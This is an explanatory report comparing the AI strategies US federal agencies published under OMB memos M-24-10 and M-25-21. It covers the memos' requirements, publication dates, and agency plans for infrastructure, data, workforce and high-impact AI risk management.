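# The AI strategies that US federal agencies had to publish under OMB memos M-24-10 and M-25-21

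## What did the two memos require, and which agencies published a strategy?

In the US federal government, an AI strategy is a public document in which a large agency explains how it will remove barriers to the responsible use of AI and raise its AI maturity, meaning its capacity to adopt AI successfully and manage the risks. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to federal agencies, has twice ordered agencies to write one. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the memo numbered M-24-10, President Biden's OMB director, Shalanda Young (2024), gave the largest agencies a year to publish their strategies. A year later, in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, President Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought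 (2025), withdrew the first memo and asked for new strategies within 180 days.

### Who owes a strategy

Only CFO Act agencies must publish a strategy. These are the 24 large departments and agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers Act, including the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation. Each must also have an AI Governance Board of senior officials to govern its use of AI. The deputy secretary or an equivalent chairs the board, and the Chief AI Officer (CAIO), who leads AI adoption and oversees risk management, is vice-chair. Smaller agencies need a CAIO but not a board.

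Vought kept the board and the CAIO but loosened some of the requirements for them. Young had required the full board to meet at least twice a year and to include an official responsible for equity. Vought dropped both requirements and lowered the minimum rank of a small agency's CAIO by one grade.

Two other documents are easy to confuse with the strategy. In a compliance plan, an agency explains how it will meet the memo's requirements. Every covered agency, however small, must produce one every two years until 2036, unless it declares in writing that it does not use AI and does not expect to. An AI use case inventory is a yearly public list of an agency's individual uses of AI, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from it. Vought set no date for renewing a strategy, so an agency that published one in 2025 does not have to publish another unless OMB asks.

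The strategy requirement in Section 2(a) of M-25-21 applies only to "each CFO Act agency". National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025), a guide for government contractors, extends it to every "covered agency", which would include independent regulators and government corporations. The article also counts the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the National Archives and the Federal Reserve Board among the agencies with strategies, though none of them is a CFO Act agency. Such agencies can choose to write a strategy, but the article's details about these three (who may waive a safeguard, who keeps the records of waivers) are what a compliance plan ordinarily contains. The two documents were easy to confuse in 2025 because they were due on the same day. Under M-24-10, the compliance plans had been due six months before the strategies.

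### From the first deadline to the second

Young issued M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, so the first strategies were due on March 28, 2025. She cited as authority Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, and two laws, the Advancing American AI Act and the AI in Government Act of 2020.

In January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, and then called for a revision of M-24-10 in Executive Order 14179, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the repeal did not address what agencies had already done under Biden's order. So M-24-10, including its strategy deadline, stayed in effect while OMB prepared a replacement.

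Vought issued M-25-21 on April 3, 2025, six days after that deadline. The memo required agencies to publish a new strategy by September 30, 2025, even if they had just published one under M-24-10.

Section 4(a) of M-24-10 had already required agencies to publish AI strategies before M-25-21 did, but later press coverage has overlooked this first round. *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, an autumn 2025 article on the federal technology news site FedScoop, describes agencies as submitting strategies "for the first time this year". Yet the Department of the Interior's *DOI Enterprise-Wide AI Strategy* (2024) dates from September 2024 and links to M-24-10. That same month, the Agriculture Department's data and AI chief, Christopher Alvares (2024), told OMB in *USDA Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-24-10* to expect the department's first strategy in the fall.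 The department later published that strategy, *AI Strategy for Fiscal Years 2025* (2025), and a second one under M-25-21. It is harder to say how many of the 24 agencies published a strategy before March 2025.

### What each memo asked for

M-24-10 listed nine items that a strategy had to include. M-25-21 listed two, but the second has seven parts, A to G, which include most of the items from M-24-10. The table pairs the two memos' requirements by subject.

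| Subject | M-24-10, section 4(a) | M-25-21, section 2(a) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | (i) Current and planned uses with the most impact on mission or service delivery | (i) The same, with "operations" added | Kept |
| AI maturity | (ii) Assessment of current maturity, and goals | (ii) Assessment of current maturity, and a plan to reach the goals that covers A to G | Kept, with an explicit plan |
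| Governance | (iii) Plans to govern AI through the CAIO, the board and a better inventory | No separate item; E mentions governance as part of managing risk | Mostly dropped from the strategy |
| Infrastructure and capacity | (iv) Plan for enterprise capacity, including infrastructure for data, computing, testing, security compliance, deployment and monitoring | A: infrastructure from development to monitoring; C: enterprise capacity for innovation | Kept, in two parts |
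| Data | Only as part of the infrastructure in (iv) | B: access to quality data, and data traceability | Now a separate item; traceability is new |
| Research and development | (v) Tools and capacity for research, in line with named national research plans | D: tools and capacity for research | Kept, without the national plans |
| Risk | (vi) Processes and infrastructure to manage risks from AI | E: the same, with information security and privacy named | Kept |
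| Workforce | (vii) Assessment of present capacity and future needs, and a plan to recruit, train and retain staff and spread AI literacy | F: the plan to recruit, train and retain staff and spread AI literacy | Plan kept, assessment dropped |
| Equity and civil rights | (viii) Plan to encourage diverse perspectives and to judge whether a use meets equity goals and civil rights commitments | None | Dropped |
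| Investment | (ix) Specific priorities for future investment, using the annual budget process | G: identify, track and facilitate future investment or procurement | Kept in looser form |
| Format | No template | OMB's template is mandatory | New |
| Public explanation | Publication on the agency's website | Publication on the website, in terms the public can understand, showing how AI investments benefit Americans | Expanded |

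M-25-21 drops only the eighth item entirely. The memo still addresses civil rights elsewhere, for instance in the impact assessments that agencies must complete for their riskiest uses of AI, but agencies no longer have to explain in their strategies how they would know whether a system treats people fairly. Young had also recommended that agencies develop the capacity to share, curate and govern data, and that they check any data they use for quality, representativeness and bias. Vought kept the first recommendation almost word for word in a footnote and left out the second.

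The loss of the workforce assessment may matter more to anyone using these documents. M-24-10 required an agency to state what AI staff it had and what staff it expected to need. M-25-21 lets an agency describe its recruitment and training plans without stating what AI staff it already has, which leaves readers little to measure progress against. An agency could still include this staffing information in its general assessment of AI maturity.

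Data traceability, one of the additions, is defined as the ability to track and internally audit the datasets an agency uses for AI, along with key metadata where relevant. The requirement to explain the public benefit is weaker than the template and publication requirements. Vought wrote that strategies "should" be understandable and transparent about how AI investments benefit the American people, but he used "must" for the template and for publication. He also told agencies to use existing tools and processes for AI governance where they can, to avoid creating more bureaucracy.

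Brookings sees the two memos as broadly continuous, and that seems right for the strategy requirements. Seven of the nine items M-24-10 required in a strategy have an obvious counterpart in M-25-21, though several of the new versions are shorter.

The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory but must still publish a strategy. A footnote in each memo exempts it only from the strategy's first item, the list of its most impactful AI uses. The same footnote lets any agency leave out information that it could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. Neither memo covers AI that is part of a national security system.

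M-25-21 states only that OMB will provide the template. It is not on OMB's public list of memoranda, and whether OMB has posted it elsewhere is unclear. The published strategies probably follow its outline, however. *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Paras Malik, 2025) and the Labor Department's *AI Strategies* (Mangala Kuppa, 2025) both open by naming the CAIO as the preparer and a more senior official as the issuer, and both cover AI use cases first. Labor then has six headings under "AI maturity goals", which correspond to six of Vought's seven parts. Part C, enterprise capacity for innovation, has no heading of its own.

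### Who published

FedScoop searched for the documents in the autumn of 2025, after the deadline, and found 14 strategies and roughly 20 compliance plans across 22 agencies. It found only a strategy for the Agriculture Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the rough count of plans is right, about twelve agencies had both documents and eight had only a plan. FedScoop found neither document for nine of the 24 CFO Act agencies.

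That was an imperfect snapshot. According to USDA's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), the department had sent OMB its plan in September, so either the department posted it late or FedScoop missed it.

NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown in their replies to FedScoop, and Justice and Defense both indicated that they would post documents later. The shutdown can explain further delays, but it is a poor explanation for missing the deadline, because agencies were open until then. The White House list of OMB memoranda includes a notice on the status of agency operations dated September 30, the day the strategies were due, and a notice on reopening dated November 12.

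The next table covers all 24 agencies, but some of its dates are more reliable than others. The most reliable come from the strategies themselves. Malik's strategy for the Treasury and USDA's *AI Strategy* (2025) are both dated September 2025. The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) and the Department of Commerce's *DOC AI Strategy Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) are among the September 2025 files on the departments' websites. Where the last column reads "trade listing", the month comes from unofficial lists for contractors, and the agency has not confirmed it. Those lists disagree about exact days, so the table gives only months.

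| CFO Act agency | Strategy under M-25-21 | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | September 2025 | Date on the document, USDA |
| Commerce | September 2025 | Website file, Department of Commerce |
| Defense | January 2026 | Trade listing |
| Education | None known | |
| Energy | October 2025 | Trade listing |
| Health and Human Services | December 2025 | Trade listing |
| Homeland Security | September 2025 | Trade listing |
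| Housing and Urban Development | September 2025 | Trade listing |
| Interior | September 2025 | Website file, Department of the Interior |
| Justice | None known | In autumn 2025 the department planned to post later, FedScoop |
| Labor | September 2025 | Trade listing; the document itself is from 2025, Kuppa |
| State | September 2025 | Trade listing |
| Transportation | October 2025 | Trade listing |
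| Treasury | September 2025 | Date on the document, Malik |
| Veterans Affairs | January 2026 | Trade listing |
| Agency for International Development | None known | |
| Environmental Protection Agency | October 2025 | Trade listing |
| General Services Administration | By early December 2025 | National Law Review |
| NASA | None known | The agency cited the shutdown, FedScoop |
| National Science Foundation | December 2025 | Trade listing |
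| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | By autumn 2025 | FedScoop |
| Office of Personnel Management | Unclear | Compliance plan out by autumn 2025, FedScoop |
| Small Business Administration | None known | |
| Social Security Administration | Unclear | Compliance plan out by autumn 2025, FedScoop |

Going by these dates, eight agencies had published a strategy by the end of September 2025, and the General Services Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may also have been on time. Seven more followed between October and January. On December 6, a month before the date in the table, National Law Review counted Veterans Affairs among the agencies that had published a strategy. But that article freely treats compliance plans as strategies, so it may have been referring to the department's compliance plan.

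The remaining seven agencies may not all have been delinquent in December 2026. The Office of Personnel Management and the Social Security Administration had each completed a parallel document, the compliance plan, and a strategy from either could easily be missing from the lists. The Agency for International Development had largely ceased to operate by July 2025.

The Justice Department is the clearest gap. Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the US Department of Justice (DOJ)* dates the department's known strategy to December 2020, before either memo. CDO Magazine's *OIG Flags US Justice Department's Outdated AI Strategy* reported in 2024, more than nine months before the M-25-21 deadline, that the department's inspector general had criticized the failure to update it.

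### Whether M-25-21 still applies

As of late June 2026, the White House list included no memo with a title indicating an amendment to M-25-21. OMB issued another AI memo in December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), but it concerns contracts for large language models. In late August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management was still advising agencies on how to apply M-25-21 to hiring tools, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

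On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the Department of Commerce's web page *Super Intelligence*. In early December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that not all agencies had complied. Anyone looking for the strategies may now need to search for both terms.

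## What do the 2025 strategies plan for infrastructure and data?

In their 2025 strategies, most agencies have similar plans: an agency-wide AI platform, a closed environment for testing tools, and a catalog of the data those tools may use. They differ in how much of this they already have and how firmly they commit to the rest. The comparison of eight agencies below draws on the strategies of Treasury, Labor, Interior, Energy, Veterans Affairs (VA), Health and Human Services (HHS) and the General Services Administration (GSA), and on National Law Review's account of the Homeland Security (DHS) strategy.

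Two of these documents give better publication dates than the earlier table. GSA's *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) is dated September 30, 2025, so GSA appears to have met the deadline. FedScoop's copy of the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Building the Future* (2025) has a print date of October 8, 2025, so the January 2026 date in the trade listings is wrong.

### Form and leading uses

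Treasury's strategy is five pages long, Labor's is 14 and HHS's is 20. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) has 22 pages of main text and is at least 40 pages long with its appendix.

Labor's contents page closely follows the memo, and GSA's published strategy still contains what look like OMB's instructions. Most of them have "GSA's" filled in, but the one on data still reads "Describe your agency's plan". These instructions are good evidence of what OMB's template contains. They also suggest where agencies were meant to cover enterprise capacity for innovation. Labor's strategy has no heading for that topic, but GSA's has the instruction on it under governance and risk management. Treasury's and GSA's strategies also share a misplaced hyphen in the heading "AI Ready-Workforce".

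Other agencies kept more of their own structure. The Department of the Interior's strategy opens with three goals of its own and covers the template's subjects in a supplement. HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* has five "pillars". VA's strategy has five priority areas, each divided into the current state, the future state and the steps between them, which makes it easy to tell what exists from what is only planned. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sets out its infrastructure plans in a table, by phase of an AI system's life.

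GSA has since edited its strategy without changing the date. In the current web version, *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025), the "AI Safety Team" of the September text is now the "AI Oversight Committee". Because a strategy can change without a new date, it is useful to keep a copy of any version quoted.

The AI uses that agencies list first are often not specific to their missions. Labor and GSA begin with chat assistants, and VA begins with general-purpose tools for employees. Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, lists office productivity tools before nuclear deterrence and scientific discovery. Other agencies start with their missions. Treasury leads with detecting money laundering and sanctions evasion, and Interior with finding critical minerals, where it says AI has cut analysis from years to weeks. HHS's deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, promises faster drug approvals,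 claims decisions and grant reviews in his opening letter.

Interior gives the most concrete examples. Its grants office used a language model to check more than 8,000 award descriptions in four hours, which it says would have taken over 500 hours by hand. Later, the same document refers to 8,000 pages instead of 8,000 awards. A National Park Service facilities employee built an assistant that drafts funding requests, and the Park Service estimates that the tool could save more than 7,000 labor days a year. Interior does not explain how it arrived at either estimate.

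### Platforms, computing power and test environments

In the Labor Department's strategy, Kuppa describes the most complete set of tools, mostly in the present tense. Staff reach them through a web portal, the AI Job Enrichment Center, which offers models from several vendors on several clouds. A team can take code, models and data from a shared repository, then test its system in a sandbox that is closed off from live services. An automated pipeline checks and releases the finished system. The plans mostly extend this setup, for example by releasing new models in phases and automatically detecting when a model becomes less accurate.

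Treasury is at an earlier stage. Malik reports a limited pilot of a secure chat tool and an AI Sandbox for data-intensive projects. The sandbox meets the "High" rather than "Moderate" level of federal information security rules. Treasury is working toward a contract with several vendors for AI coding tools that all its software teams can use. It also plans a physical AI Innovation Center, where employees can try tools away from operational networks. Malik intends to offer all the bureaus the same AI tools through a Treasury Common Services Center, which Congress recently approved.

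Interior's strategy consists almost entirely of plans for future work. Its chief information officer will lead the creation of an enterprise AI platform that keeps internal data separate from the models wherever possible, so the department can replace a model without exposing the data. Commercial cloud services will run generative AI for general work, and the department's own high-performance computing centers will handle sensitive or unusually demanding jobs.

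As of September 2025 the Department of Energy operated the world's three fastest supercomputers. It also has AI testbeds at seven facilities, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where staff test models for vulnerabilities before anyone relies on them in the electricity grid. The department has difficulty spreading AI beyond specialized science, and it acknowledges uneven adoption, isolated data and aging systems. Still, most of its infrastructure plans are for research: more secure test environments, with access for researchers by merit review, and laboratories in which AI helps choose and run experiments.

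HHS has already made ChatGPT available to everyone in the department. Its larger plan is a "OneHHS AI-integrated Commons", a shared stock of computing power, data, models and test environments, so that each division would not have to build its own. HHS will favor American-made technology and, where it can, open-source tools. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) prefers to buy general-purpose tools that it expects to become commodities. Local VA sites may pilot approved tools that headquarters cannot yet provide if they register the pilot centrally and report the results.

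Several agencies also want faster security approval. One main form of approval is an authorization to operate, which is an agency's permission to run a particular system. VA has a new process that can give a product an initial authorization within 60 days. According to National Law Review, Homeland Security is moving to continuous authorization, which replaces periodic re-approval with constant monitoring, and plans to give its AI developers access to existing secure systems. The other main form is through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which reviews cloud services once so that many agencies can use them. GSA is helping to speed up FedRAMP through an initiative called 20x, but does not state how long a review should take.

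### USAi and GSA's low-price deals

GSA's plans matter to other agencies because it buys and runs technology for them. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform on which agencies can try commercial AI models without building their own test environment. The launch announcement lists chat, code generation and document summarization as features, all free to agencies. An agency can use the chatbot directly or connect its own software to the models through an API. In a separate console, staff can run the same tests on several models, compare the answers and export the results for an audit.

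GSA sorts its own uses of AI into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** is the USAi chatbot, which employees use to draft documents, summarize notes and look up policy.
- **Tier 2** consists of programs that call models through the API, for instance to draft procurement documents or correct errors in large datasets.
- **Tier 3** is AI built into existing products, including face matching on Login.gov, the government's sign-in service.

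GSA's tiers measure how deeply AI is built into other software, although GSA presents them as a progression from low-risk to high-impact uses. Tier 3 includes both face matching and the routing of help-desk tickets, which poses far less risk to people's rights. A use's tier is therefore a poor guide to how much oversight it needs.

MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. Bordoloi (2026), in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*, cites MeriTalk but gives the number as 16, so one figure is probably a mistake. GSA planned to start charging for the platform in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. In MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026), GSA's AI chief, Zach Whitman, said that many agencies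 have only one or two large cloud providers, which limits the models they can use. He sees USAi as a supplement to those services, not a competitor.

GSA also negotiates prices for the whole government through its OneGov program. In autumn 2025, FedScoop reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were offering agencies their models for $1 or less over the following year. Labor plans to use OneGov, but neither Labor nor GSA discusses in its strategy what happens to its costs when such introductory prices end.

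Few of the other strategies depend on GSA's tools. HHS uses "GSA-sourced tools" and links to USAi, while Treasury mentions GSA only as a training partner. The separate compliance plans show slightly wider use. FedScoop found that at least seven of about 20 plans mentioned GSA, USAi or the OneGov deals. Of those seven agencies, Labor, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission plan to draw on GSA's tools or vendors. Three of the other mentions concern training or a discussion forum, and the last is in GSA's own plan.

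### Data catalogs, access and traceability

GSA has the clearest procedure for data. It centers on the Enterprise Data Solution (EDS), the agency's central data platform and catalog. The GSA strategy describes these steps, here in the order in which a project would meet them:

1. The project team registers every dataset it will use in EDS, with its origin, quality and sensitivity.
2. The system's owner documents how staff collected and prepared the data. Data for AI development must also meet standards for representativeness and coverage.
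3. The team obtains access. Sensitive data requires explicit clearance and a valid authorization to operate.
4. As the team builds the model, EDS records the data sources, the processing steps, each training run and each version of the model.
5. Before release, the team tests the system and explains in an impact statement how others can audit and contest its decisions.
6. After release, reviewers check periodically whether the data has changed or the model has got worse. They can have it retrained or retired, and the owner must register the system again every year.

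The record from step 4 makes the data traceable. If a model flags the wrong contracts, an auditor can trace that version of the model back to its training run and dataset. This should work well for models that GSA trains itself. But with a commercial chatbot, the developer holds the training data, and GSA can trace only what its own staff put in. The strategy requires documentation for "all AI systems" without addressing this difference.

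Step 2 still includes a check for representativeness, which M-25-21 no longer recommends. Department of the Interior officials also promise to address bias in data sources.

Kuppa relies on similar records at Labor. A "model card" documents each model's purpose, performance, limits and data sources, and a central system keeps logs that nobody can alter. Staff get curated data from an Enterprise Data Platform that runs on Snowflake's software. A single API gateway controls access to internal datasets and lets Labor share data with other agencies.

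At Treasury, Malik is still working with the bureaus to learn what data they use, how it is structured and what restrictions apply. Staff will then mark the data that AI systems may not use and keep it separate from those systems. Interior will appoint data stewards to enforce quality standards, and it plans to create shared catalogs. Like HHS, it has adopted the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

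HHS is still finalizing policies on which data it owns and which belongs to its industry partners. VA wants to name a steward for every system that supplies data to AI tools. It also plans to make core data on all veterans available across the department, so that different AI tools use the same facts.

The Department of Energy has the broadest data plans. It lists over 3,700 data assets on the government's open data site, and a 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, directs it to have the national laboratories prepare scientific data for AI. This work will supply data to the American Science Cloud, a system shared by government, universities and companies. However, in its compliance plan, the Department of Energy (2025) cites laws that protect certain data from public release, including laws on cooperative research agreements and small business grants.

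### How specific are the plans?

The next table shows whether each agency makes any commitment that an outsider could check. A target counts only if the agency gives a number for it. Energy's rows cover the infrastructure and data chapters of its main text.

| Agency | Subject | Named system | Measurable target | Date | Sum of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Infrastructure | AI Sandbox | None | None | None |
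| | Data | None | None | None | None |
| Labor | Infrastructure | AI Job Enrichment Center | None | None | None |
| | Data | Enterprise Data Platform | None | None | None |
| Interior | Infrastructure | None; the planned platform has no name | None | None | None |
| | Data | None | None | None | None |
| GSA | Infrastructure | USAi | None | None | None |
| | Data | Enterprise Data Solution | None | None | None |
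| Energy | Infrastructure | El Capitan and other supercomputers | None | None | None |
| | Data | American Science Cloud | None | Fiscal 2025–2028, for its wider data strategy | None |
| Veterans Affairs | Infrastructure | VA GPT | Initial authorization within 60 days | None | $1.25 per user per month, for VA GPT |
| | Data | Summit Data Platform | Access in under a week; 10 more AI uses on VA's data platforms | Fiscal 2026, for the 10 uses | None |
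| HHS | Infrastructure | OneHHS AI-integrated Commons | Sample measures without numbers | None | None |
| | Data | Part of the Commons | Sample measures without numbers | None | None |
| Homeland Security | Infrastructure | API gateways, without a name | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| | Data | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Most agencies can name a system, but only VA gives numbers for its plans. VA says the new route makes approval in 60 days possible, but does not promise that every product will get through in that time. Its target of 10 more AI uses is firmer. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, 2026, so VA should now be able to say whether it met that target.

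Among the remaining agencies, HHS comes closest to setting measurable targets. It lists possible measures, such as the time staff need to get and prepare a dataset, but gives no starting figures or goals, so almost any result would count as progress. Interior states that its strategy "sets clear milestones for progress", but the document gives no dated milestones for infrastructure or data.

### Planned spending

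The strategies reveal almost nothing about future AI spending. Most agencies answered the memo's item on investment with procedures.

The only price in the table is for VA GPT, the Department of Veterans Affairs' internal chat tool. VA reports more than 100,000 users, so at $1.25 per user per month the tool would cost about $1.5 million a year. VA estimates from user feedback that the tool saves each user roughly 10 hours a month. It does not explain what the $1.25 includes, and its strategy gives no budget for expanding the tool or for anything else.

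Treasury's strategy gives the most detail about who will control the money. The department's AI Governance Board will manage a central fund for high-priority projects and those that serve several bureaus, while the bureaus will keep most of the funding for putting AI into use. The strategy does not give the size of the central fund. Labor will collect quarterly reports on AI investments, and GSA will record the funding source of every AI use and track consumption on USAi to forecast demand. HHS intends to prioritize funding for shared platforms over separate systems for each division.

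Actual sums are more likely to appear in budget documents. *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* (2025), from the market research service GovWin IQ, draws on Homeland Security's fiscal 2026 budget request as well as its policy documents to describe the department's plans.

### Do the plans address the barriers agencies reported?

FedScoop compared the barriers that agencies described in their 2024 and 2025 compliance plans and found them mostly unchanged. Data and IT infrastructure were among the most common.

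Energy's 2025 compliance plan repeats its 2024 complaints almost word for word. The department has trouble getting high-quality data, and its staff cannot use the latest AI tools because the services are still waiting for FedRAMP authorization. Energy's strategy addresses the data problem at length, but its infrastructure and data chapters propose only to streamline the department's internal process for authorizations to operate, which would not shorten the wait for FedRAMP. That wait depends more on GSA's 20x initiative than on anything Energy can do alone.

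VA's plans better match the problems it reported. In its compliance plan, VA again reported trouble accessing authoritative data. In its strategy, it promises access to its data platforms within a week and common core data on all veterans. GSA's compliance plan also repeats its 2024 wording on the need for high-quality data products and for pilot projects to test whether AI uses are viable. EDS and USAi address both needs. But repeated wording is weak evidence that a barrier persists, since an agency may have reused last year's text.

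Homeland Security listed no barriers in 2024. Its 2025 compliance plan focuses on barriers in IT infrastructure and data governance, and the continuous authorization in its strategy directly addresses some of them.

Transportation had not yet identified its barriers in 2024 either, but it gave the bluntest diagnosis in 2025. According to its compliance plan, the department has innovative ideas but faces "structural impediments to execution": poor access to computing tools, too little data ready for AI, and slow security and compliance processes. If other agencies have the same problem, collecting more ideas will not help them much. Labor's strategy includes a framework for finding new uses of AI and a portal where staff can request them, but Labor has also built much of the infrastructure to carry them out. Interior has many promising pilots but does not yet have the platform that would spread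 them across the department.

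## What do the 2025 strategies promise on workforce and risk management?

FedScoop found that many agencies listed a shortage of AI skills as a barrier in their 2025 compliance plans. In response, their strategies promise plenty of training but give much less detail on hiring. All the strategies promise closer control of high-impact AI, which is subject to M-25-21's strictest rules, but their procedures vary widely.

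### Training, hiring and retention

M-25-21 asks for fairly little on workforce. Vought writes that federal employees should know at least the basics of using AI responsibly, and encourages agencies to recruit people who have built and run AI systems. Agencies should also track their need for AI talent but do not have to publish the results. The table compares six of the strategies.

| Agency | General AI literacy | Specialist training | Hiring | Retention | Numbers |
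|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Introductory courses; compulsory training on the AI use policy | Advanced courses for engineers and developers | Links with companies and universities | No specific measure | None |
| Labor | Courses for business, executive and technical staff, at three levels | Group courses and career certificates, both planned | Standard job descriptions for new AI roles | No specific measure | None |
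| Interior | Basic training for all staff | Advanced courses in data science, machine learning and AI ethics | List of skills to recruit | Wider career paths; recognition for AI work | None |
| GSA | Online courses, workshops and demonstration days | Separate courses for developers, buyers and lawyers, among others | Special pay rates, direct hiring, fellowships | Clear promotion paths, job rotation, recognition | None |
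| Energy | Seminars and staff-led groups | Courses matched to each employee's needs; cross-training in the laboratories | Internships, scholarships, existing hiring powers | No specific measure | None for hiring or training |
| Veterans Affairs | Course on generative AI | Support for clinicians and other staff who develop AI projects | "AI Corps"; fellowships | No specific measure | At least 10 experts in the AI Corps; course for 100% of computer-based staff |

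Only the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives targets, and its hiring target, an AI Corps of 10, is small. VA has more than 400,000 employees, so that would be about one expert for every 40,000 employees. Two central teams are supposed to spread AI skills to regional health networks and program offices. VA gives no date for either target.

VA may struggle even with 10. GAO (2025) told Congress in September 2025 that VA had difficulty hiring and developing an AI workforce. VA's acting Chief AI Officer, Kimberly McManus, has since promised to invest more in training and AI literacy, according to MeriTalk.

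GSA has the strongest hiring tools, since it can offer special pay rates and use direct hiring, which skips some of the usual competitive steps. At Labor, Kuppa acknowledges that AI specialists are scarce and competition for them is strong, so the department will also look for experienced IT specialists and college graduates it can train in AI.

The Department of Energy instead gives a number in its compliance plan, which describes a pilot program with the National Science Foundation to train 500 new AI researchers by 2025. The plan is dated October 2025 but does not include how many people the program had trained by then. The department also reports completing a government-wide survey of AI talent, which it is using to track its own AI positions and vacancies. Agencies therefore have at least some of the staffing figures that M-25-21 no longer requires in a strategy.

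### Automation and staff cuts

Two departments directly address whether AI will replace staff. USDA wants AI to "empower employees, not replace them", and plans to consult employees about its effects. The Department of the Interior wants AI to "augment rather than replace human expertise". The Department of Energy (2025) uses almost the same phrase in its generative AI policy of December 29, 2025, but applies it to human decision-making. This is a weaker assurance for employees, because an agency can keep a person in charge of every decision and still employ fewer people.

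VA and Labor are more specific about the work AI will take over. VA expects many routine computer tasks to become automatable within a few years, and it wants AI to handle all routine inquiries from veterans. Labor plans to use AI agents to eliminate manual tasks in its back offices. Both departments say this will free staff for more valuable work, but neither estimates how many jobs it will affect.

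The agencies' workforce plans do not discuss the staff cuts of 2025. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, reports that 317,000 federal workers left the government that year. A recruitment drive under Biden had brought in at least 200 AI experts, and many were still on probation, which made them easier to lay off. The government also cut whole digital teams, including GSA's 18F and Homeland Security's AI Corps. Langevin concludes that it is now hard to tell how much AI expertise remains or where it is.

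This is good evidence that the government lost some of the people it would need to carry out the strategies. It does not show that the losses led any agency to scale back its plans, and the 317,000 departures cover every occupation. The Office of Personnel Management has since promoted programs such as TechForce, which hires early-career technologists for two years. Langevin considers this emphasis too narrow because agencies also need lasting in-house expertise.

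### What M-25-21 demands for high-impact AI

Under M-25-21, an AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, eligibility for federal benefits, the identification of criminal suspects, and the hiring and firing of federal employees. Agencies must also apply the definition to uses that are not on the list. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the Chief AI Officer (CAIO), who can overrule the official at any time. The agency must publish a summary of each such decision.

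A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision, but the words "principal basis" leave room for judgment. For example, if a benefits office uses AI to summarize medical records and staff decide claims mainly from the summaries, the tool is probably high-impact. If staff read the records themselves and use the summaries only to find the right pages, the office could argue that the tool is not high-impact.

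Section 4(b) requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. **Testing before deployment.** If the agency cannot see the model or its data, it must test the system from outside, for example by sending it questions and checking the answers.
2. **An impact assessment.** This covers the purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
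3. **Monitoring** for declining performance, security problems and harm to rights.
4. **Training** for the people who operate the system.
5. **Human oversight**, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Human review and appeals** for people whom a decision harms, where appropriate.
7. **Feedback** from users and the public, where appropriate.

M-25-21 exempts pilots from the minimum risk management practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency must still apply those practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum number of users or months, so a large pilot could run for a long time without the full safeguards.

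A CAIO can also waive individual practices for a particular system by finding in writing that a practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. No other official can grant a waiver. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. An agency with no waivers must say so publicly.

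Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. They must be ready to report this to OMB and must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

### Reviews, monitoring, privacy and security in the strategies

Kuppa's strategy for the Labor Department describes the fullest set of controls. Every AI system must go into a central inventory and receive a risk tier before it can proceed. High-impact systems also undergo independent testing, and the department plans to add ways to roll back or shut off a system. The strategy lists all seven minimum practices, but it still cites the withdrawn M-24-10 as a standard for audits.

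At GSA, a central team reviews every request to use AI, and the governance board approves high-impact uses. At Treasury, the AI Governance Board directly oversees only high-impact uses, and the bureaus manage the rest, provided that they use approved tools and follow common standards. This should make low-risk projects faster, but a bureau could keep a high-impact use from the board by misclassifying it. The bureaus report the uses they manage to a department-wide AI Council, which gives Treasury's AI leaders a chance to catch such mistakes.

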